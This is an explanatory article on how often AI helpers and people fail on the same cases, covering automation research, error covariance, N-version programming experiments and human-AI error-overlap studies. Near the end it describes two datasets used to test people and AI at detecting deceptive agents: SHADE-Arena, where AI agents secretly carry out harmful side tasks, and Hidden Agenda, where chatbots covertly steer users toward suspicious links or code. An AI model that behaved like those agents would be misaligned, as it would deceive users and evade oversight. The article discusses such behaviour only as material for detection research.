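# Do AI helpers fail on the cases where people most need help?

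## What the claim says and where it comes from

An AI helper is a system that advises a person, or does part of a task, while the person stays responsible for the result. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, a car's lane-keeping system, and an assistant that writes code for a programmer to review. Developers usually describe such systems by an average, the share of cases the system gets right, where a case is one input, such as a mammogram, a stretch of road, or a programming task. Researchers who study automation have long worried that this average can be high even when the system gives little help on the cases people wanted it for.

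As an invented example, suppose an emergency doctor checks 1,000 X-rays for broken bones and, working alone, gets 950 right. The hospital buys an AI helper that also gets 950 right. If the helper's 50 errors fall on the same X-rays the doctor misreads, it can't correct any of the doctor's mistakes. Because the only possible answers are broken and not broken, the helper will give the same wrong answer as the doctor on those 50 X-rays, and the doctor may well take the agreement as confirmation. Now suppose another helper also gets 950 right, but its errors all fall on X-rays the doctor reads correctly. This helper has the right answer for all 50 of the doctor's mistakes, so it could help correct them, although the doctor would still have to work out when to believe it.

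The outcome that matters to the patient is joint failure, where the AI's output is wrong or missing and the person's final decision is wrong too. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) borrows the idea from safety engineering, where a system with two checkers fails only if both miss the same hazard, and criticises AI benchmarks for scoring the AI alone. The reasoning is sound when the checkers work separately, but less reliable when a doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding, because a wrong answer can lead the doctor to abandon a right one. Research on human-AI teams also argues against judging an AI by its average accuracy alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes the ideal team as one in which the person's and the AI's mistakes overlap as little as possible, and *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) compares the most accurate AI to the top-ranked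 tennis player, who may not be the best doubles partner. The covariance of the two sets of errors measures exactly how much their overlap adds to the rate of joint failure.

### Three propositions in one claim

"AI helpers fail on the cases where people most need help" sounds like a single claim. It contains three, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

1. The AI errs more on hard or novel cases than on the routine ones that make up most of its average.
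2. People are weak on the same cases, and weaker still after relying on an AI.
3. A wrong answer from the AI makes the person's own error more likely.

A hard case is one with a high chance of error, so we need to say whether it is hard for the AI, the person or both. A novel case is unlike those in the AI's training data, or unlike those the person has practised on, and it need not be hard for either.

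An AI's errors can cluster on cases that its user finds easy. Software that reads invoices might fail whenever someone scans a page upside down, though any clerk could still read it. People also make mistakes in long additions that a calculator wouldn't make. Difficulty is shared only when the same cases are hard for both the person and the machine, and the X-ray example assumes that this overlap is complete. Real helpers could fall anywhere between the two products in that example.

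The proposition about people's weakness has two parts, the difficulty of the cases themselves and the loss of skill. A faint fracture is hard to see however long a doctor has used the AI helper. Skill loss, meaning a fall in a person's unaided performance after a period of using a helper, builds up over time. It may also matter little if it affects only some cases. If a doctor loses skill only on the plain fractures that the AI reads reliably, patients will notice nothing until the AI is unavailable. Experiments and field data are needed to show whether people do lose skill in this way, and how quickly.

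The remaining proposition concerns reliance, which means letting the AI's output shape one's decision. Reliance is often good, since a right answer can correct a person's mistake, but it can cause errors when the AI's answer is wrong or missing. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, names two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Both can happen in easy cases. For example, a driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign makes an error of commission in a case the driver would have found trivial alone.

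Keeping the propositions apart matters because each calls for a different remedy. Regular practice without the AI may restore a skill, but it won't help with a fracture that nobody can see on the X-ray. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* raises the option of showing the AI's answer only after the person has given one. This might protect the person's judgement from a wrong suggestion, but it wouldn't help with the 50 X-rays that the person and the AI both misread anyway. For those, the hospital needs a different AI or a different second reader.

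Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish reviewers who defer to the aid from reviewers whose competence has declined, and both from experts who have not been following the current situation. The experts' problem arises at the handover, when the AI stops, or should stop, and the person must take over. For example, a driver whose skills are intact can still be disoriented for the first few seconds after looking up from a phone.

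### What "most need help" can mean

The other half of the claim, "the cases where people most need help", is just as vague. It could mean cases that people often get wrong without help, rare cases, novel cases, or cases where a mistake has serious consequences.

Two driving examples show how these meanings differ. Reversing into a tight parking space is hard for many drivers, but it happens every day, it is familiar to both driver and system, and a mistake usually causes only a scratch. A ladder lying across a motorway lane at noon is rare, may well be new to the car's software, and could kill someone, but an attentive driver sees it and steers round it. A car that parks itself perfectly but does not recognise ladders gives excellent help in one sense of the phrase (difficulty) and poor help in the other three (rarity, novelty and stakes).

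Rare and novel are the easiest pair to confuse. If a developer collects thousands of images of an uncommon cancer, the cancer is still rare in the clinic but no longer novel to the AI. An ordinary X-ray can become novel to the AI when the hospital replaces its scanner, even if the radiologist hardly notices the change. Rarity is a problem mostly because an overall score weights each kind of case by the case mix, meaning how often each kind occurs in the trial or in real use. A helper could therefore fail on every instance of a rare condition and its score would barely drop.

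Higher stakes make an error more serious without making it more likely. If the question is whether a helper prevents wrong decisions, "cases where people most need help" should first mean cases that are hard for people, because a right answer doesn't improve a decision the person would have got right anyway, though it may save time. The stakes then determine how much each failure matters, and the mix of cases determines how many failures to expect.

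### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Most modern versions of the worry trace back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks, and does not discuss AI. The automatic systems Bainbridge had in mind hold temperatures and flows at set values, while a human operator watches them in case something goes wrong.

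Bainbridge argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will try to remove them from the system, but will still leave them the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. She calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose them to suit people, and designers often give little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

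Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct, making the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may have become a novice. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, since a strange reading could come from a fault in the process or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and unusual actions are necessary. They are then unlikely to have the above-average skill and lighter-than-average load they need.

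Knowledge also depends on use. People more easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. She distinguishes this long-term knowledge from awareness of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

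Monitoring is no easier. People cannot watch a display for long when almost nothing happens on it, so an alarm is needed, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge asks on what basis the operator should accept or reject the system's decisions if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

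Two later passages are the most relevant to today's AI helpers. The first is about computers that give advice. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions alone, and gets no practice in thinking the problem through. The second contains the best summary of the paper: by removing the easy parts, "automation can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". She ends with the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training. She suggests letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that is impossible, training them on a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies.

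The paper is an argument supported by a few laboratory studies, and it is more careful than some of the later work that draws on it. Bainbridge allows that automation may help at difficult moments, as when an autopilot frees a pilot to think during an emergency. She called the tasks left to people "arbitrary", though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises her as having shown that automation leaves humans with the hardest residual tasks. A task that is hard to automate can be easy for a person, as the ladder on the motorway is. In her account, the difficulty comes from the abnormal state of the plant and the operator's lack of practice. The paper therefore gives strong reasons to expect skill loss and bad handovers, but it offers very little on whether people and machines find the same cases hard.

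### From control rooms to AI helpers

Later authors developed points that Bainbridge had covered only briefly. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) studied software that suggests flight plans to airline dispatchers and pilots. "Brittleness" is their word for such software's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. They examined whether this still works when the computer makes its suggestion while the person is still assessing the problem. This is already close to the full claim about AI helpers, that the software fails on novel cases and the person who is supposed to correct it may have been swayed by its suggestion.

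The popular form of the claim comes from aviation. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk to a conference on automated vehicles, the design researcher Norman (2014) repeats a well-known motto of the field that automation takes over the easy parts but fails when things get difficult and people need it most. Norman credits Bainbridge with an early warning and adds that drivers have much less time to respond than pilots. An airliner in trouble is usually about ten kilometres up, so its well-trained crew has several minutes to find the fault, while a driver has a second or two and has seldom had any training since the driving test. He also says that the last few per cent of driving situations contain the hardest challenges, but he means hardest for the technology, and drivers may not find the same situations hard.

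The motto assumes that the machine stops when it can't handle a case, but many AI helpers never stop. If a hospital gives its software an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, the software may return an answer in the usual format, so the doctor gets no signal to take over. Bainbridge had written that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A handover therefore has to include the moment when the AI should stop but doesn't.

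Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. They argue that oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that demand deep familiarity and skill, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these. They also consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise what it does, which demands more of the user. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting may be harder, and it applies less well to a helper that gives one piece of advice about one X-ray.

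Programmers who work with these tools every day disagree about how much the loss of skill matters. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers and described a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. One engineer expected the skills to come back if needed. Another doubted that programming would return to how it was before such tools, in which case losing the skills would matter little. A colleague was less concerned about being able to do the work alone than about being able to use the AI safely on the tasks that mattered.

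## How shared difficulty raises the chance that both fail

In the X-ray example, the doctor and the helper each got 50 of 1,000 X-rays wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5% of 5% of the X-rays, or 2.5 in 1,000. The actual overlap was 50 X-rays for one product and none for the other. Covariance measures how far each overlap is from the 2.5 expected by chance.

### The covariance identity

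For each case, let A be 1 if the AI's output is wrong or missing and 0 if it is right, and let H be 1 if the person's decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of A over all cases is the AI's failure rate, and the average of H is the person's. A × H equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the joint failure rate.

The covariance of A and H is the average of (A − average of A) × (H − average of H). Multiplying out the brackets leaves the average of A × H minus the product of the two averages:

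Cov(A, H) = P(both fail) − P(AI fails) × P(person fails)

Moving the product to the other side gives the identity:

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(person fails) + Cov(A, H)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any person and any AI, whether or not the person sees the AI's output. The covariance is the excess joint error, meaning the joint failure rate minus the rate expected if the two failed independently. For the doctor's unaided answers, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475 with the product that shares all the doctor's mistakes, and −0.0025 with the one that shares none. When both are usually right, overlap can therefore add far more joint failures than its absence can remove. Compared with independent failure, full overlap here adds 47.5 joint failures per 1,000 X-rays, while no overlap removes 2.5.

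### Why two parties that never communicate still fail together

The identity gives the size of the overlap but doesn't explain it. The doctor's and the AI's errors can overlap because the doctor copies the AI, but they can also overlap when neither sees the other's answers.

Suppose that 90% of the X-rays show either an obvious fracture or none, and that the doctor and the AI each have a 1% chance of error on these. The other 10% show faint fractures, and each has a 41% chance of error on them. Each is still wrong on 5% of X-rays overall. If their errors are independent within each group, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, on an X-ray in the first group and 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%, on one with a faint fracture. Across all the X-rays, both fail on about 17 in 1,000, nearly seven times the 2.5 in 1,000 expected from multiplying their overall error rates.

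A rule that assigns each case its chance of failure is a difficulty function. Write a(x) for the AI's chance of failing on case x and h(x) for the person's. If they work separately, their chance of both failing on that case is a(x) × h(x). Averaging over the case mix gives

P(both fail) = average of a(x) × average of h(x) + Cov(a(x), h(x))

The covariance is now between the AI's chance of failing and the person's, taken across cases. It is positive when difficulty is shared, meaning that cases that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for the person.

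Two parties can be independent on every single case and still be dependent overall, because one party's failure is evidence that the case is hard. If all we know about an X-ray is that the doctor misread it, the chance that it is faint rises from 10% to 82%. The AI's chance of misreading it rises from 5% to 34%, even though the doctor has not influenced the AI.

### The software experiments

Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s, when they were deciding how far to trust computers in aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. One popular safeguard was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the majority answer is used. If versions failed independently, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million.

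In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

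Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates imply about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. By chance, the two would be expected to fail together less than once.

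Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. The program had to check whether three radar points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest and got surprisingly similar answers, so they suspected that some parts of any problem are simply harder than others. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch the one-off slips and leave behind the misconceptions that many people share. In that case, testing each program more thoroughly would lower its failure rate but make the remaining failures more alike.

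Knight and Leveson were careful to limit their result to the one application they had tried. Some advocates of N-version programming still attacked the work, and the two researchers published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misdescribing it. A second opinion was still useful in the experiment. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports that majority votes among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the gain would have been much larger.

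### From one difficulty function to two

The theory appeared at almost the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a whole population of programmers who might write a given program. For each input, the difficulty is the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. Take two programmers at random, and a(x) and h(x) in the formula above become the same function. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, a measure of how much it varies, so

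P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, because independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a program that can receive only five different inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, with difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on only 0.58% of uses, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003%. They actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. Uneven difficulty can also greatly increase the number of versions a system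 needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is a voting system that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but the system needs seventeen with the uneven difficulty they assumed.

The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that the population could produce, so two particular programs may still fail on completely different inputs. Similarly, a hospital that buys one product for a handful of doctors has only a few pairs, each made up of a doctor and the product. The hospital has reason to expect that the doctors and the product will fail on some of the same cases, but it can't work out how many from the theory.

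A doctor and an AI are also a poor fit for a model in which both come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) generalises the model to versions that come from different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, which is closer to their situation. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the excess chance of joint failure, compared with independence, is the covariance between the two functions. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so if programs from one method tend to fail where those from the other do well, the pair can fail together less often than two independent programs would.

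For a long time, it was unclear whether this happens outside theory. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues also caution against pursuing difference for its own sake, because a partner with very different weaknesses may have more of them. For example, suppose a doctor errs on 5% of cases. If a helper also errs on 5%, and the covariance between their errors is 0.01, both fail on 1.25% of cases. If the helper errs on 30% but its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, both fail on 1.5%.

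### The experiments repeated with AI programmers

AI systems that write code have made these experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 missile specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most failures came from two similar conditions in the specification. Both require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or vendor often made no difference, and many pairs of programs from different vendors failed on the same inputs. Voting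 helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

That experiment is close to the Eckhardt-Lee setting, with AI in place of students. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question about AI helpers because it pairs programs written by people with programs written by AI models. The human programs came from an online programming contest archive and predate AI coding tools. The AI programs came from 14 language models. Both groups of programs were written for the same three small problems about numbers.

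The overlap depended heavily on the problem. On one problem, about 43% of the programs written by people failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, compared with only about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models. Programs from the freely downloadable models also often failed on those inputs. On another problem, people's programs mostly worked, while the AI programs failed widely on almost every input, possibly because their output did not match the exact format the tests required. If so, this weakness of the AI has little to do with what people find hard.

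To compare pairs fairly, Almeida and colleagues matched groups of programs by average failure rate, then measured how much rarer failures become when a system fails only if both its programs do. On the remaining problem, with programs that fail on average once in 100,000 inputs, pairing two human-written programs made failures 212 times rarer, pairing two AI-written programs 119 times, and pairing one of each 407 times. Independent failures would have made them 100,000 times rarer, so even the mixed pairs shared most of their weak points. On the first problem, some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, so negative covariance can occur without anyone planting errors. These figures deserve some caution, because in groups this reliable a single remaining fault can dominate the result.

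### When the person sees the machine's output

The programmers in these experiments never saw another version's answers before finishing, but someone using an AI helper usually sees its output before deciding. Their failures can then also overlap because a wrong output changes the person's decision. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, extended the software models to cover this. Their example is a tool that marks suspicious features on mammograms for a reader, who decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. They consider only patients who have cancer. The tool fails if it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer, and the reader fails by not recalling the patient.

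They began with a model that follows the official procedure, in which the reader examines the films alone and only then looks at the marks. A feature escapes detection only if both overlook it, so the earlier formula applies to this step. The reader must then still judge correctly whether the feature is probably cancer. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers really keep these steps apart, or that they judge a feature the same way whoever noticed it. They replaced the model with one that makes no assumption about how the marks affect the reader. For each class of cases x, it needs the machine's failure rate and two failure rates for the reader, one when the machine fails and one when it succeeds. The difference between the reader's two rates is their index t(x):

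t(x) = P(person fails | machine fails) − P(person fails | machine succeeds)

Here the vertical bar means "given that", and all the rates are for class x. The reader's overall failure rate in the class is then

P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) + P(machine fails) × t(x)

If t(x) is 0, the reader does equally well whether the machine is right or wrong, and if it is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. t(x) doesn't measure the benefit of having the machine, because the model contains no figure for a reader working without one. Readers who had learned to distrust the tool and ignored every mark would have a t(x) of 0, but the marks might still distract them enough that they do worse than they did without the tool.

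The worked example has two classes of cancer, easy and difficult. Strigini and colleagues chose illustrative numbers that are realistic in size but do not describe any real product. The bottom three rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in real use | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails if machine fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
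| Reader fails if machine succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |
| Both fail | 0.013 | 0.369 |

When the classes are weighted by their shares, the machine fails on 10.4% of cancers and the reader on 18.9%. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 0.104 × 0.189, or about 2.0% of cancers. Instead, both fail on 0.9 × 0.0126 + 0.1 × 0.369, or about 4.8%. The difficult tenth of the cancers accounts for 0.0369 of that 0.0482, or about 76% of the joint failures.

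The case mix matters a great deal. In the example, the trial that produced these rates contained 20% difficult cancers instead of 10%. With that mix, the reader misses 23.5% of cancers rather than 18.9%, and the joint failure rate is 8.4% rather than 4.8%, even though the machine and the reader each perform the same as before on every class of case. Reweighting the classes can correct for this, provided that readers behave in the clinic as they did in the trial.

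### Which errors are worth fixing

Suppose the developer can cut the machine's failure rate tenfold on either easy or difficult cancers, but not both. Easy cancers are nine times as common, so improving the machine on them would lower its own overall failure rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, compared with 6.7% if it improved on difficult ones. Anyone comparing the two improved machines by average accuracy would choose the one that is better on easy cancers.

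That would be the wrong choice for patients. The improvement on easy cancers lowers the reader's failure rate only from 0.189 to 0.187. On those cases t(x) is 0.04, so readers do nearly as well when the machine fails as when it succeeds, and a correct mark helps them little. The improvement on difficult cancers lowers the failure rate to 0.171, because t(x) is 0.5 there.

Even that gain is smaller than the fall in joint failures suggests. With the machine improved on difficult cancers, joint failures drop from 4.8% to 1.5% of all cancers, but the reader still misses many of the cancers the machine now catches, because the reader overlooks 40% of difficult cancers even when the machine marks them correctly. With a perfect machine, the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers. Getting below that requires better readers, or readers who make better use of the marks. A falling joint failure rate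 can therefore make a helper look more useful than it is unless the final decisions are also checked.

The calculation assumes that the reader's two rates stay fixed when the machine changes. Strigini and colleagues expect this assumption to work for small changes, but note that readers who sense that a tool has improved may pay less attention. They add that this might not happen in screening, where cancers are rare and the machine misses few of them, so readers may see too few of its failures to notice a drop.

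### Shared difficulty or reliance?

The excess joint error in the example is 0.0482 − 0.0197, or 0.0286 when calculated from unrounded figures. Some of it may arise because the same cancers are hard for both readers and the machine, and some because the machine's failure to flag a cancer misleads readers. The law of total covariance, a standard result in probability, can partly separate these two effects because it splits any covariance into a part between classes and a part within them.

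The part between classes is the covariance of the machine's and the reader's failure rates across the two classes. Both fail more often on difficult cancers. The machine fails on 0.41 of them and 0.07 of the others, and the reader fails on 0.605 and 0.143. If their failures were independent within each class, both would fail on 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.605, or about 0.0338 of cancers. Subtracting the 0.0197 expected if failures were independent at the overall rates leaves about 0.0141, which is the effect of the shared difficulty captured by the two classes.

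The part within a class is the excess that remains when every case has the same label. It equals P(machine fails) × P(machine succeeds) × t(x). For difficult cancers this is 0.41 × 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.121, and for easy ones it is 0.07 × 0.93 × 0.04, or about 0.003. Weighting these values by how common each class is gives a total of about 0.0144, so the excess divides almost equally between the two parts.

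Strigini and colleagues warn against calling the within-class half the reliance effect. A high t(x) may mean that correct marks help readers with a class of difficult cancers. But it may also arise when the marks affect nobody, because the class mixes easier cancers, which the reader and the machine both tend to catch, with harder ones, which both tend to miss. They suggest that "coherence index" would in that case be a better name for t(x), since it measures how closely the reader's successes follow the machine's, whatever the cause.

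The example's numbers are consistent with this. Suppose that 41 of every 100 difficult cancers are so faint that the machine never marks them and readers miss 90% of them. The machine always marks the other 59, and readers miss 40% of those. Suppose also that readers would miss the same share of each group whatever appeared on the screen. Every figure in the table stays the same, including the t(x) of 0.5, but no reader is relying on the machine. The difficult class's contribution to the within-class half then comes from shared difficulty that the two labels were too broad to capture.

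The between-class covariance could also be too high, because it uses the reader's actual failure rates, and the 0.605 for difficult cancers may include some that the reader would have caught if the machine had marked them. If missing marks caused all of t(x), measuring what readers find hard by their failure rates with correct marks, 0.14 and 0.40, would lower the between-class covariance from 0.0141 to about 0.0080.

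The two explanations lead to different decisions. If missing marks cause the extra misses, improving the machine on difficult cancers prevents about 18 more missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, as the model predicts. If readers would have missed those cancers anyway, the same improvement leaves the failure rate at 0.189. A developer with only the table could not tell which would happen. Strigini and colleagues thought that separating the two explanations would take a more detailed analysis, perhaps with larger trials, and might not be feasible.

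## Whether AI systems and people fail on the same cases

In the mammogram example, readers saw the machine's marks before they decided, so the figures could not show whether shared errors came from cases that were hard for both or from reliance on the marks. When the person and the AI answer the same questions separately, neither can influence the other, so any shared errors beyond those expected by chance must come from a tendency to fail on the same cases. Researchers have compared people with general-purpose AI models in this way on exam questions, web searches, forecasts and conversations with deceptive chatbots. They have mostly found some overlap, but people still correctly answer a fair share of the questions the AI gets wrong.

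### Why errors might overlap or diverge

The simplest reason people and AI systems fail on the same cases is missing evidence. If a fracture lies behind another bone in the only X-ray, neither the doctor nor the AI can see it. More training won't help either, but a second X-ray from another angle would help both.

AI systems and people can also fail on the same cases because the AI learned from people. If doctors label the training images and mark a certain kind of faint fracture as "not broken", an AI trained on those labels will learn their mistake. If the same doctors also label the test images, the mistake will count as a correct answer, and the developer will see neither the error nor the overlap. Labels based on a later CT scan would expose both. Language models face a similar risk, since they learn from text that contains people's misconceptions.

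People and AI systems can fail on the same cases simply because those cases are rare. A radiologist may meet a particular bone tumour only a few times in a career, and an AI trained on images from the same hospitals will have few examples to learn from. Both may miss the tumour, even though anyone who had seen twenty might recognise it at once. Training the AI on images from a hundred hospitals could prevent many of these shared failures.

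Other differences make AI systems and people more likely to fail on different cases. A language model can compare every line of a long document with every other line, while a person skims and gets tired. A person has spent years dealing with salespeople, swindlers and physical objects, while the model has only been trained on text about them. Cameras and radar detect some things that eyes miss, and vice versa.

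### How to score the overlap

When a person and an AI are both usually right, how often they agree is a misleading measure of whether they fail on the same cases. If a doctor and an AI are each right on 95% of X-rays and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 90.25% and both wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% by chance. In the earlier example with faint fractures, joint failures were nearly seven times as common as chance would predict, yet the doctor and the AI agree on 93.4% of X-rays, only 2.9 percentage points more.

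The phi coefficient, φ, avoids this by rescaling the covariance from the previous section. With a and h for the overall failure rates of the AI and the person,

φ = Cov(A, H) / √(a(1 − a) × h(1 − h))

φ is 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if both fail on exactly the same cases, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. In the faint-fracture example, φ is 0.0144 / 0.0475, or about 0.30. When failures are rare, a modest φ can therefore mean a large increase in joint failures over the number expected if errors were independent.

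Researchers who compare human and machine vision generally use a close relative called error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), took it from Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both parties are right or both are wrong. The numerator of κ is twice the covariance between their failures, so κ and φ always have the same sign. They are equal if the two parties have the same failure rate.

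*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images designed to be unlike those that large vision models see in training, reports a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. The result may not carry over to ordinary images that are merely hard to make out.

Both scores fall when one party is much more accurate than the other, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that their errors overlap little. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of cases, a person errs on 20%, and the person also errs on every case the AI gets wrong. The overlap is as large as it can be, but φ is only 0.46 and κ only 0.35. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low error consistency that earlier work had found between people and vision models. Using recordings of monkeys' brain activity, it also reports a κ of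 only 0.22 between the monkeys themselves, which gives a baseline for the 0.13 between the monkeys and the artificial networks.

### Who was right on each question

The broadest comparison so far is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted. Three to five of the study's 420 participants also answered each question, and their majority answer counted.

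Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right, and set aside some of the remaining questions for tuning. On the other 952, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of these questions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. FACTS Search asks for facts that people can look up online, and SHADE-Arena contains records of AI agents, some of which secretly carry out a harmful task alongside their assigned one.

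| | All eight sources | FACTS Search | SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 952 | 180 | 64 |
| Both right | 390 | 113 | 13 |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 43 | 24 |
| Only people right | 85 | 12 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 211 | 12 | 13 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 148 | 7 | 16 |
| φ | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

Across all eight sources, people were wrong on 71% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 41% of those it got right. People and the AI therefore tended to fail on the same questions, but people still correctly answered 85 of the 296 that the AI got wrong.

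Part of this overlap comes from combining sources that differ in difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the AI got only 19% right and people only 12.5%. If errors were independent within each source, both would be wrong on about 182 questions, compared with 148 if errors were independent across all the questions. Differences between the sources therefore account for just over half of the excess of 63, and the rest comes from overlap within sources.

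Low AI confidence is another sign that a question is hard for both the AI and people. Xu and colleagues tested both on 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI's accuracy fell to 37.7%, and people working without seeing its answers got 35.2% right. People's usual accuracy on the same mix of sources would have been about 45%.

Hidden Agenda shows the least overlap between AI and human errors. In its conversations, a chatbot presents itself as a helpful tutor, but in some it is secretly trying to make the user click a suspicious link, run code or find a researcher's email address. The AI misjudged 11 of the 60 conversations and people misjudged 10, and Xu and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as almost entirely separate. The small overlap alone is weak evidence that each is especially good at the cases the other misjudges, because unrelated errors at these rates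 would coincide on fewer than two conversations on average, and on none about one time in nine.

The subject of the errors is more informative. The conversations that only the AI misjudged involved social manipulation, such as steering the user towards an email address, while those that only people misjudged involved technical threats, such as bad links disguised as learning materials. In SHADE-Arena, similarly, people noticed frauds they knew from everyday life, and the AI noticed that an amount of money didn't match the instructions. The researchers found both patterns by reading the errors afterwards, so the patterns need to be tested on new cases. The negative φ for SHADE-Arena could also be due to chance, because it comes from 64 records.

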